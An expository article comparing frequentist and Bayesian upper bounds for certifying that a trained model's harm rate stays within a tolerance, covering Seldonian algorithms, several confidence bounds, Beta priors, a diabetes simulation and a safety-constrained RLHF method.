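# Frequentist and Bayesian bounds for certifying that a learning algorithm meets a safety constraint

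## What a safety test claims and what its probability refers to

Before releasing a trained model, a developer may want evidence that it causes harm no more often than some stated limit. In a safety test, the developer tries the model on a sample of cases, computes from the results an upper bound on its rate of harm, and releases it only if the bound is low enough. Samples can mislead, so every such test has some probability of error, which statisticians define and limit in two main ways. A frequentist test limits how often the procedure would pass an unsafe model if it were repeated on fresh data. A Bayesian test limits the probability that this particular model is unsafe, given the data and a starting assumption about which harm rates are likely. A developer can report either result as "we are 95% sure that the harm rate is below 1%", and a reader cannot tell from that sentence which of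 the two claims the developer means.

### What goes into the test

A safety test evaluates a candidate, which is the trained model or policy that someone submits for release. The candidate must meet a safety constraint. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) writes this constraint as g ≤ 0, where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The user chooses g but doesn't know its value for any model, and has to infer it from data. Suppose a candidate c does harm at an unknown rate p per use, and the developer tolerates a rate of at most p0 = 1%. Then g(c) = p − p0, and the constraint holds when p is 1% or less.

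The developer can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from trials. These should be held-out trials, which played no part in training or choosing the candidate, because training fits a model to its own data and makes it look safer there than it is. Even on held-out trials, the observed harm rate is an unreliable estimate of p. A candidate that does harm in one use out of ten has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without harm, which gives an observed rate of zero. The test therefore computes an upper bound U on p that allows for chance, and certifies the candidate only if U ≤ p0. A refusal may mean that the candidate is unsafe or that 20 trials are too few to tell.

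The tolerance p0 limits how often a released candidate does harm. The error level δ, set at 5% in the running example, is the probability of error that the test allows. These two percentages are easy to confuse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), in a summary of the "Seldonian" algorithms that Thomas and colleagues introduced, gives as a sample constraint that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". That 5% is a tolerance, and δ must be specified separately. Thomas and colleagues explain that how likely a solution is to cause harm is a property of the solution and does not depend on the data collected. Their algorithms use data to control the probability of returning a solution that is too likely to cause harm.

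### The vocabulary, on 300 clean trials

Say the developer runs 300 independent held-out trials and sees no harm at all.

The *likelihood* is the probability of 300 clean trials, read as a function of the unknown p. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the likelihood is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% if p is 1% and 74% if p is 0.1%. The result is therefore about fifteen times as likely at the lower rate, though this does not by itself make the lower rate probable.

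Calculating a probability for p also requires a *prior*, the distribution that someone assigns to p before seeing the test data. A developer with no particular view might spread it evenly from 0 to 100%, which puts 99% of the weight on rates above the 1% tolerance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to total one, which gives the *posterior*. With the even prior, 300 clean trials reduce the probability of violation (p > 1%) from 99% to 4.9%.

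A *credible bound* is an upper limit below which the posterior places probability 1 − δ. In this case it is 0.990%.

A *confidence bound* uses no prior. It is an upper limit computed by a method that, over repeated samples, gives a limit at or above the true value at least 1 − δ of the time, whatever that value is. For 300 trials with no failures and δ = 0.05, the usual bound is 0.994%, the failure rate at which 300 trials would have exactly a 5% chance of producing no failures.

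*Coverage* is how often a bound contains the true value, over repeated samples at one fixed value. Fix p at 1% and imagine running the 300 trials many times over. The confidence bound drops below 1% only when the run is clean, which happens 4.9% of the time, so its coverage at p = 1% is 95.1%. At p = 2% the bound misses when a run contains no harm or just one, and coverage is 98.3%. (Harms come in whole numbers, so coverage cannot sit at exactly 95% everywhere. The definition asks for at least that.)

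The two bounds, 0.994% and 0.990%, both fall within the tolerance, so the candidate passes either way. The even prior has the same effect as one extra clean trial. The two methods often agree this closely when there is plenty of data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which explains this agreement. Under regularity conditions and a correct model, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and credible and confidence intervals come to coincide. The two kinds of interval still have different interpretations, and their values can also differ in small samples.

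### Two guarantees in the same symbols

Write D for the data and U(D) for the bound that the test computes from them. The two guarantees are:

A frequentist bound U(D) satisfies Pr over D [ p ≤ U(D) | p ] ≥ 1 − δ for every value of p. A Bayesian bound satisfies Pr over p [ p ≤ U(D) | D ] ≥ 1 − δ for the data actually observed.

The inequality inside the brackets is the same in both lines. In the frequentist line the harm rate is fixed and the data vary, while in the Bayesian line the data are fixed and the harm rate is uncertain.

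*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) clearly shows how similar frequentist and Bayesian guarantees can look. The paper derives lower bounds on a policy's performance in sequential decision problems where the true transition probabilities, P*, are unknown. A lower bound on performance serves the same purpose as an upper bound on harm. One theorem uses a concentration inequality to construct a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over the data D, given P*. The next uses a posterior to construct a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over P*, given D. The two formulas differ only in the label for the set of plausible transition probabilities, a subscript, and what follows the conditioning bar.

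Petrik and Russell also remark formally that under Bayesian assumptions P* is the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset, while in the frequentist approach the dataset is random and the guarantee is conditional on P*. Yet they use one term for both. They define a "safe return estimate" by the Bayesian formula, then apply the term to the frequentist bound as well, and say they will specify which probability they mean unless it is clear from context. That is reasonable among specialists, but someone who reads a certificate without the paper won't have that context.

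A Bayesian gate in recent use looks like this. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting safety policies over a system's lifetime, takes the counts s for and c against a general policy rule, forms the posterior Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) for the rule's reliability θ, and brings the rule into play only if the lower δ-quantile of that posterior reaches a threshold τ. It follows at once that Pr(θ < τ | s, c) ≤ δ. The counts are fixed and θ is the uncertain quantity. The same proposition bounds the rule's expected failure rate by (1 − τ) + δ. With τ at 99% and δ at 5% that is 6%, six times the failure rate that the threshold appears to promise, because up to 5% of the posterior could in principle sit on dreadful rates. (With a Beta posterior built from a few hundred clean cases, the actual expectation is far lower.)

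The frequentist reading goes back to Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. He wrote down both statements but discarded the one conditional on the observed sample, because on his theory of probability a constant cannot have a 99% probability of lying between two given numbers. It either lies between them or it does not. He compared it to the thousandth decimal of π, which is unknown to most people but is not random. The harm rate of a finished candidate is also fixed but unknown. The limits vary with the sample, so he required that they enclose the true value with a fixed probability, whatever that value is.

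Neyman justified his intervals by how often they would be right in the long run, which need not consist of repeats of one experiment. A statistician might face a thousand different problems, each with a different unknown quantity and kind of data. If every interval has a 99% chance of being right, about 99% of the thousand statements will be right. Neyman compared the statistician to the bank in a game of chance whose odds are the same however the gamblers bet. This is attractive for safety testing because the test's owner does not need to know how developers come up with their candidates.

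Suppose a candidate is unsafe, so p > p0, and the test certifies it anyway. Then U ≤ p0 < p, so the upper confidence bound U is below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ, here 5%. The false certification rate, the probability over repeated data that a violating candidate is certified, is therefore at most δ at every unsafe value of p. With a credible bound, the guarantee is instead that whenever U ≤ p0, the posterior probability of violation is at most δ.

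People often read a frequentist guarantee as a Bayesian one. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and find it in the writing of researchers who recommend confidence intervals. They distinguish the procedure, which has a 95% success rate before the data are collected, from the particular interval it produces, to which frequentist theory assigns no such probability. Neyman had already asked whether, once the sample is drawn and the limits are 1 and 2, there is a 99% probability that the true value lies between them, and his answer was "obviously in the negative".

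A deliberately silly example from Morey and colleagues shows that a procedure's confidence level need not be the probability that a particular interval is correct. The procedure draws two observations from a continuous population and reports an interval containing every real number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure for the mean, but anyone who sees the output knows whether the interval contains the mean. A safety test can have the same flaw. Suppose it ignores the trials, rolls a twenty-sided die, and reports an upper bound on the harm rate of 0% on a one and 100% on anything else. The bound covers any positive harm rate 95% of the time, so the test's false certification rate is exactly 5%. But it also certifies safe candidates 5% of the time, so its certificates give no evidence of safety.

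### 125 certificates, 45 of them wrong

The die is an absurd test. A good one can still produce a bad batch of certificates.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are barely unsafe, with harm rates slightly above 1%, and 100 are safe. Each barely unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and each safe one has an 80% chance. The 300-trial test behaves roughly like this if the safe candidates do harm at a rate of about 0.07%. On average, 45 unsafe and 80 safe candidates pass, so 36% of the 125 certified candidates are unsafe.

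The test met its guarantee. Each unsafe candidate had a 5% chance of passing, and 45 of the 900 did. But that guarantee applies to the 900 unsafe candidates, and anyone who deploys a certified candidate is choosing from the 125 that passed. Before the test, the odds that a candidate is unsafe are nine to one. A safe candidate is sixteen times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so among those that pass the odds are nine to sixteen.

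The share of certificates that are wrong depends on the pool. With 500 unsafe candidates and 500 safe ones, it falls to about 6%. It also depends heavily on how far the unsafe candidates are above the 1% limit. If the 900 did harm at a rate of 2%, the 300-trial test would pass about two of them, and under 3% of its certificates would be wrong. A harm rate of 1.01% hardly seems catastrophic, but a certificate is supposed to mean that the rate is 1% or less, and with the 900 unsafe candidates at 1.01%, more than a third of certificates are wrong.

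Critics saw the difficulty as soon as Neyman presented the idea in 1934. Morey and colleagues quote the statistician Bowley, who wondered in the discussion whether the "confidence" might be a "confidence trick". He argued that after seeing the data, we know that either the quantity is within the limits or something improbable has happened, and that weighing the two possibilities requires a judgement about how likely different values of the quantity were beforehand. That judgement is a prior, which the method was meant to do without.

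Someone who knew the pool could use that knowledge to set a prior. If the probability of violation starts at 90%, 300 clean trials lower it to 36%. A Bayesian test with δ = 5% would not certify the candidate until it had about 550 clean trials in total.

Neyman called the Bayesian solution theoretically perfect but thought it would rarely be usable, for two reasons. The unknown quantity is seldom a random draw from anything, and even when it is, its distribution is usually unknown. He allowed that filling the gap with an intuitive prior is legitimate under other theories of probability, such as Harold Jeffreys's, which let a probability rest on background knowledge. But an intuitive prior does not guarantee the long-run error frequency Neyman wanted. If a 5% error probability comes from a prior that does not match the candidates actually tested, the share of wrong certificates may not be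 5%.

Frequentists reply that Bowley wanted something the method was never meant to provide. In a later paper that Morey and colleagues quote, Neyman wrote that the user of an interval decides to behave as if the true value were inside it, and that this decision involves no belief. This is coherent as a policy for a regulator who wants to cap the pass rate of unsafe candidates, but it is less useful to a hospital that has one certified model.

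### The opposite failure

A Bayesian guarantee can hold even when the false certification rate is high. Suppose a different pool has 900 safe candidates that do harm at a rate of 0.1% and 100 unsafe ones that do harm at a rate of 2%. The tester uses this pool as the prior, so the prior is correct. After 45 trials without harm, the posterior probability that a candidate is unsafe is 4.5%, which is within the 5% the test allows, so the test certifies it. About 860 safe candidates and 40 unsafe ones pass. About 40 of the 900 certificates are therefore wrong, as the posterior predicts, but the false certification rate is 40% because 40 of the 100 unsafe candidates passed.

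Over the whole pool, the credible bound falls below the true rate in about 40 of 1,000 cases, an average error of 4%, but all 40 are candidates with a true rate of 2%, where the bound's coverage is 60%. Haußmann and colleagues give the formula for coverage averaged over draws of the parameter from the prior, and note that this differs from coverage at each value of the parameter, which credible intervals do not in general guarantee. If the prior puts 95% of its weight on safe rates, a test with δ = 5% can certify every candidate without collecting any data. Its average error is then 5%, but its false certification rate is 100% because it certifies every unsafe candidate.

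Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who chooses the candidates. If they are drawn from the prior, 95% of the certificates are correct, and that may be all a buyer cares about. If a developer who knows the test submits mostly candidates at 2%, the 95% figure no longer holds, because the pool doesn't match the prior. Even with an even split between the two kinds of candidate, about 30% of the certificates issued under the same 45-trial rule would be wrong. The frequentist cap would still hold for the changed pool, since it applies separately at each value of p.

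### The assumption both tests share

Both bounds in the 300-trial example use the likelihood (1 − p)^300, which assumes that the trials are independent and that each causes harm with probability p, the same probability as in deployment. If the test cases differ from the deployment cases, the test measures some other rate, and neither a confidence bound nor a credible bound corrects for this.

Neyman warned near the start of his paper that conclusions about a population are usually false when the sample is selected systematically and not at random. Petrik and Russell state their sampling assumption explicitly. Both of their constructions require every recorded transition to come from the true process, but place no requirement on the policy that generated the logged data.

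Suppose a candidate does harm in 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of difficult ones. If 5% of the test requests are difficult, the harm rate on the test set is about 0.35%. If a quarter of requests after deployment are difficult, the rate rises to about 1.3%. The candidate then satisfies the constraint on the test distribution but violates it in use. More trials from the test mix would make the result more misleading, because the bound would tighten around 0.35%. With 10,000 trials, either bound would typically be below 0.5%, which is well within the tolerance but far below the deployment rate.

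Haußmann and colleagues class this as domain shift, a kind of uncertainty that more data from the original source does not reduce. Most methods for quantifying uncertainty are calibrated only when training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the reported uncertainty rises after a shift for only some of them. The two bounds above would not rise, because they depend only on the number of trials and the number of harms. A prior on p does not help if it describes the harm rate on the test mix. The developer would have to model the difference between the two mixes, or bound the harm rate separately for ordinary and difficult requests and weight the results by the deployment mix, which must be known.

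## Computing a frequentist safety bound

Several formulas give a confidence bound on the harm rate, but they require very different amounts of data. If a test finds no harm, one valid bound certifies a harm rate of at most 1% after 299 trials, while another requires about 15,000.

Thomas and colleagues used a bound of this kind at the end of training to decide whether the algorithm may return the trained model. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

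### From a definition of harm to a decision

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the algorithm's output on D. The user fixes g and δ, so only D is random. The requirement therefore applies to the algorithm. Over all the datasets it might have received, it must return a model that violates the constraint with probability at most δ. Thomas and colleagues considered putting the condition on a single model instead, but rejected the idea for Neyman's reason, that a given model either is safe or isn't.

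The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the simplest procedure that meets the requirement. The user first specifies g and δ, which are p − 1% and 5% in the running example. To do so, the user only has to be able to tell whether a single case is harmful, because the algorithm estimates g by averaging over cases. If there are several constraints, each has its own δ and its own guarantee. With two constraints at 5% each, the chance of violating at least one could be as high as 10%. Setting each δ to 2.5% lowers that limit to 5%.

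Next the algorithm splits the data into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂. The proportions are a matter of judgement. Thomas and colleagues put 20% into D₁ and 80% into D₂ for a regression algorithm, and a worked example in Giguere's *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021) splits the data evenly.

The algorithm then selects one candidate using only D₁. The guarantee holds for any training method, but a method that optimizes only accuracy or reward will often produce a candidate that fails the safety test. The tutorial's algorithm therefore searches for the best candidate that is predicted to pass, by calculating on D₁ what the test would calculate on D₂. These predictions tend to be too optimistic because the search has fitted the candidate to D₁. To compensate, the algorithm doubles the margin of error in the prediction, a correction described in the tutorial as "a hack". A poor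 correction would make the algorithm fail to return a model more often, but would not affect the guarantee.

Finally, the algorithm computes an upper bound U on g(c) from D₂. It returns the candidate c if U ≤ 0, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee still holds after training because the data are split. Once D₁ is fixed, the candidate is fixed too, and D₂ is a fresh sample for testing it. If that candidate is unsafe, the confidence bound ensures that it passes with probability at most δ. This holds for every candidate D₁ might have produced, so it also holds on average over D₁.

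### Why returning nothing counts as safe

"No Solution Found" is a possible value of a(D), so g needs a value for it. Giguere sets that value to zero, which makes a refusal satisfy the constraint. (The 2017 preprint prints g > 0 for a refusal, which would count every refusal as a violation. This looks like a slip, because the same passage goes on to call an algorithm that always refuses Seldonian.)

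A refusal counts as safe because it leaves the existing system in place, such as a doctor's current prescription or the previous version of a model. That system may violate the constraint, so a refusal is safe only in the sense that the algorithm adds no new harm. Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework suits problems where the existing system can stay in use, and may not be viable where the algorithm has to make some other decision.

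A refusal can also mean that the user has asked for something impossible, in which case more data would not help. Thomas and colleagues give an example in which no predictor could meet two fairness requirements together on their synthetic data. The requirements were equal average predictions for two groups and equal average prediction errors. After any refusal, a developer will be tempted to train another candidate and try again. A later section discusses the problem with retries.

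An algorithm that rejects every candidate meets the requirement but is useless. A developer therefore also needs to know how often the safety test passes safe candidates, which depends heavily on the choice of bound.

### Five ways to compute the bound

Suppose the safety data consist of n trials, k of which show harm. Each trial has a harm score X, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. X̄ is the average score, V is the sample variance and s is its square root. The last column below gives the number of trials, all without harm, at which each bound first reaches 1% with δ = 5%.

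| Bound | Upper limit on the harm rate | Main assumption | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | the p at which k or fewer harms in n trials has probability δ | independent yes/no trials with the same p | 299 |
| Hoeffding | X̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) | independent scores between 0 and 1 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | X̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) | independent scores between 0 and 1, with the same distribution | 862 |
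| Betting | the largest rate that the bets described below have not ruled out | scores between 0 and 1, with the same mean whatever came before | 299 or more, depending on the stakes |
| Student t | X̄ + t·s / √n, where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom | a normally distributed average | 2 |

The **Clopper–Pearson** limit is the harm rate p at which the binomial probability of k or fewer harms in n trials equals δ. With no harms, that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). To certify a tolerance of 1% with δ = 0.05 and no harms, the developer needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, which means 299 trials. Allowing one harm raises the requirement to 473 trials, two harms to 628, and three to 773. The Clopper–Pearson limit is also a quantile of a Bayesian posterior, as the next section explains.

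**Hoeffding's** inequality covers any score with a known range, so it can handle harms graded by severity, which Clopper–Pearson can't. Giguere's worked example applies it to the same problem as the running example, where a model may cause some negative event in at most a fraction τ of cases and each held-out case scores 0 or 1. With no harms, the margin √(2.996 / 2n) must fall to 0.01, which requires 14,979 held-out trials. Giguere splits the data evenly, so the total is about 30,000 cases.

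The margin is so wide because it depends only on n. It has to be wide enough for the most variable score possible, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a variance of 0.25. A harm that occurs 1% of the time, however, has a variance of about 0.01. The margin also shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n.

The **empirical Bernstein** bound replaces the worst-case variance with the sample variance, V. A sample can understate the true variance, especially when it happens to contain no harms, and the last term in the formula allows for that. If no harms occur, V is zero and only the last term is left, which falls to 1% at 862 trials.

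**Betting** bounds use an imaginary gambler who thinks harm is rarer than some rate m. She starts with one dollar, and after each trial her money is multiplied by 1 + λ(m − X), where λ is a stake she chose before the trial. If the true harm rate is m or higher, the game is fair at best, so by Markov's inequality she finishes with 20 dollars or more at most 5% of the time. If she does finish with at least 20 dollars, the developer can rule out a harm rate of m or higher at δ = 5%. To certify the candidate, the developer only needs to run the game at m = 1%.

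If she bets as much as she can without risking debt, each clean trial multiplies her money by 1/0.99. She then reaches 20 dollars after 299 clean trials, the same number Clopper–Pearson requires, but a single harm leaves her with nothing. If she bets half as much, she needs 595 clean trials, but a harm only halves her money, and she needs about 138 more clean trials to recover.

The **Student t** bound fails badly on this example because it assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which an average based on a few rare events does not. If a run shows no harm, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper limit is zero too, even after only two trials. A candidate that does harm in one use out of ten would pass a two-trial test 81% of the time. Longer tests reduce the problem only slowly. With 300 trials, the bound still passes a candidate that shows one harm,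 because the limit is 0.88%. A candidate barely above the 1% tolerance shows at most one harm in almost 20% of such tests, so the false certification rate is nearly four times what δ allows. At 3,000 trials, it is still about 8%.

### How often a safe candidate passes

The 299-trial test is the shortest that can certify a candidate at these settings, but it often rejects safe ones. The table gives the chance of passing each of three Clopper–Pearson tests, which allow as many harms as possible while keeping the limit at or below 1%.

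| True harm rate | 299 trials, no harms allowed | 1,000 trials, up to 4 harms | 3,000 trials, up to 20 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 92% |
| 1% (the tolerance) | 5.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

A candidate with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, fails the 299-trial test 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a harm rate of about 0.017%, roughly one-sixtieth of the permitted rate. A candidate at 0.5% would usually pass a test with 3,000 trials, but that is ten times as many trials to run.

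Hoeffding's bound makes this much worse. At 14,979 trials it allows no harms, and a candidate with a 0.1% harm rate would pass about three times in ten million. With 20,000 trials the bound allows up to 26 harms, and the same candidate passes 92% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson test with 473 trials and one permitted harm also passes it 92% of the time. For yes/no harms, then, Hoeffding's bound requires about forty times as many trials with no added benefit.

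### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Many harms are not yes-or-no outcomes, and bounding them with exact guarantees may require more data than anyone has. For these cases, Thomas and colleagues proposed approximate bounds, such as those based on Student's t or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They called the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian, because they only approximately guarantee that the probability of returning a violating model is at most δ. The accuracy of this guarantee depends on whether the approximation suits the data, so they ask designers to state their assumptions. They also point out that medical researchers rely on the same approximations in high-risk work.

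One experiment compared how much data an algorithm needs with Hoeffding's bound and with the t bound on a synthetic problem. The algorithm predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for their résumés, and the average prediction error may differ between two groups by at most 0.1. It needed around 500,000 data points to return a model more than half the time with Hoeffding's bound, and about 1,500 with the t bound. In 2,000 runs at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never returned a model that violated the constraint, and the t version did so less than 5% of the time.

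Hoeffding's bound needed three hundred times as much data as the t bound in this experiment, but the conditions were close to ideal for the t bound. Thomas and colleagues generated aptitudes and résumé scores from normal distributions, so the prediction errors of any straight line are normal within each group, as the t bound requires. The experiment therefore shows how much data Hoeffding's bound needs, but not how the t bound behaves when its assumption is wrong. The calculation above suggests that the t bound behaves poorly for rare yes/no harms, and there is little reason to use it for them because Clopper–Pearson is exact and needs a manageable amount of data.

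### The diabetes simulation

The 2017 preprint also includes a medical example. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before meals, and works out the dose from a formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR.

A doctor first guesses each patient's CF and CR, then adjusts them over later visits. If CR is too low, the patient injects too much insulin, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality rate.

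Thomas and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could improve the settings without making hypoglycaemia worse. They tested this on one simulated adult patient, using a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The doctor's starting guess was a range, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15, and the patient used a new random pair from that range each day. The algorithm could then move the patient to one of 27 narrower ranges. The constraint required a measure of hypoglycaemia to be no worse than under the starting range, with δ = 5%.

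This algorithm did not split its data. Because the 27 candidates were few and listed in advance, it tested all of them on the same days, using t bounds at a stricter level. It computed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the starting range, and allowed each an error probability of 0.05/28. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of those probabilities, so it stays within 5%. Among the candidates that passed, the algorithm returned the one with the best predicted blood sugar control. (All the data came from the starting range, so the algorithm had to reweight them to evaluate each narrower one, a technique that the section on logged data explains.)

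Without the safety constraint, the same algorithm always returned a new range, and with little data it often chose one that increased hypoglycaemia. After roughly 75 days of data, about 95% of its choices were harmless. The quasi-Seldonian version sometimes returned a new range after a single month, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always by six months. It never increased hypoglycaemia in 200 simulated trials. For this patient, the safety guarantee required one to three months of extra data.

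With no failures in 200 trials, the Clopper–Pearson formula puts the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, for this patient and this set-up. The result depended partly on a second, imperfect model of the patient, which the algorithm used to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without that model, the algorithm sometimes returned a worse range, though still well under 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues say they chose a single patient because they only wanted to show that such an algorithm can work with a realistic amount of data. Simulating one patient can't show how often the method would fail across patients.

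### A held-out safety test for language models

Eight years later, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to score well on those predictions. The paper builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which uses separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. A reward model learns to score helpfulness, and a cost model learns to score harmfulness. Safe RLHF then trains the language model for reward while holding its average cost below a threshold, but does not guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold.

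The new method adds a Seldonian guarantee. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so the average must fall some distance below the threshold. The multiple combines four times a t margin for the training batch with twice a t margin for the safety data. After training, the algorithm computes a t bound on the average cost over held-out prompts (4,000 in the main experiments) and returns the model only if the bound is low enough. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, which they set at 10%, assuming that the cost estimates are normally distributed. This assumption makes the method quasi-Seldonian in the 2017 terminology. An appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's bound for costs with a known range.

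An experiment to check the guarantee ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, resampling a training set of 1,000 each time. All 30 models were safe by the cost model's standard when evaluated on a large held-out dataset. Thirty successes are just enough to be informative, because a procedure that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4.2% chance of succeeding in all 30 runs. However, the runs aren't fully independent, because they all drew on the same underlying data. The experiment shows that the cautious training works, but it gives no direct evidence on how well the t bound catches an unsafe model, because all 30 candidates passed the safety test.

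In another experiment they trained a Llama model with three billion parameters under five increasingly strict cost thresholds, once each. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, and the new method met all five. They also had GPT-4o mini compare responses to 100 new prompts. It preferred the new method's response to Safe RLHF's on harmlessness in 46 cases and the reverse in 29, and on helpfulness in 55 cases against 30. So the extra caution didn't produce a timid model. (As printed, the safety test compares the bound on cost with zero and not with the chosen threshold, which makes no difference only when the threshold is zero.)

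A more serious worry is that the guarantee limits the average score from a learned cost model, and an average can look acceptable when many very mild responses offset a few terrible ones. The score's zero point is also unreliable. The cost model learns from comparisons, so its training objective depends only on the difference between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every cost leaves the objective unchanged, yet the main experiment defines "safe" as an average cost of zero or less. Safe RLHF's training objective had extra terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A developer who wants to certify that at most 1% of responses do harm would do better to have people label a random sample of held-out responses as harmful or not, and apply Clopper–Pearson to the number labeled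 harmful.

### What takes the place of a prior

Frequentist safety bounds rely on assumptions about how the developer collected the data rather than on a prior, and the developer can get those assumptions wrong just as easily as a prior.

The trials have to follow the sampling model the bound assumes. Suppose a developer writes 30 test prompts and makes ten versions of each by changing a few words. If the candidate responds the same way to all ten versions, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30. A candidate barely above the 1% tolerance would then pass the zero-harm test about 74% of the time, and the bound computed from 300 trials would still be 0.994%.

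The bound also depends on the population that supplies the trials. Giguere tested Seldonian algorithms with fairness constraints on student data and changed the students' racial mix after training. The guarantee no longer held for the standard algorithms. It held for his modified versions as long as the mix changed only within given limits, but these versions generally needed more data and were somewhat less accurate.

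The developer also has to fix the number of trials before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 trials with no harms allowed, sees one harm, and continues to 473 trials because a plan of that length allows one. The candidate then has two chances to pass. At a harm rate of 1%, its total chance of passing is about 7.6%, although each plan on its own keeps that chance within 5%. Betting bounds can avoid this problem, as the section on stopping early explains.

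Lastly, the safety data must play no part in choosing the candidate. Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm can choose any model that looks safe on the same data, the probability of an unsafe choice can grow to δ times the number of models. Keeping D₂ out of the training code is easier than keeping it from influencing the developer. A developer who reads the failed test transcripts, rewrites the system prompt to fix them, and runs the same 299 trials again has used the safety data to choose the candidate. The formula will still return 0.997%, but its confidence guarantee no longer holds.

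## Choosing a prior and computing a Bayesian safety bound

A Bayesian safety bound needs the same assumptions about the trials as a frequentist one, plus a prior. Given the prior, the calculation takes one line. The choice of prior matters most when a test finds no harm. Depending on the prior, the tester can certify a 1% tolerance after 298, 191, or 16 clean trials.

### The Beta posterior and its upper limit

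For harms that either happen or don't, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) spreads probability over rates between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Increasing a moves the prior's weight towards high harm rates, and increasing b moves it towards low ones. If n trials produce k harms, the likelihood is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the Beta(a, b) prior, so the exponents add and the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The tester therefore adds the number of harms to a and the number of clean trials to b.

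The credible bound U is the 1 − δ quantile of this posterior, which most spreadsheets can compute with their inverse Beta function. As before, the candidate passes if U ≤ p0.

The even prior from the 300-trial example is Beta(1, 1), the *uniform* prior. After n clean trials the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), which assigns probability (1 − x)^(n + 1) to rates above x. To certify the 1% tolerance at δ = 5%, the tester needs 0.99^(n + 1) ≤ 0.05, so 298 clean trials are enough. Clopper–Pearson, the exact frequentist bound from the previous section, requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05 and so needs 299.

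The *Jeffreys* prior is Beta(½, ½). Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the answer doesn't depend on the scale used for the unknown quantity, such as the harm rate or its logarithm. Its density rises steeply near 0 and 1. After n clean trials the posterior is Beta(½, n + ½), and its 95% limit, computed numerically, first drops to 1% at 191 trials.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is also a Bayesian bound, the 1 − δ quantile of the posterior Beta(k + 1, n − k) that results from a Beta(1, 0) prior. If n numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, at most k fall below p exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest is above p, and the (k + 1)th smallest follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The binomial probability of k or fewer harms at rate p therefore equals the probability that a Beta(k + 1, n − k) variable exceeds p. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the p at which this probability equals δ, so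 it is the 1 − δ quantile of that distribution.

Beta(1, 0) is *improper*, meaning its total probability is infinite. Its density, 1/(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 1, where the candidate does harm on every use. A single clean trial turns it into Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which is why the two requirements are 299 and 298. Zhao, Robu and colleagues found the same constant difference of one when counting failure-free miles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), though at that scale it is too small to see on a graph.

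The harm rate has a 95% posterior probability of being below the Clopper–Pearson limit only for someone who starts from a Beta(1, 0) prior. That prior amounts to believing that the candidate almost certainly does harm every time, which few people believe about a candidate submitted for release.

### What a prior is worth in trials

Because the tester adds trial counts to a and b, a prior can stand for trials that nobody ran. Beta(1, 200) gives the same bound as Clopper–Pearson with 200 extra clean trials. People often measure a prior's weight as a + b, which makes the uniform prior equivalent to two trials and the Jeffreys prior equivalent to one.

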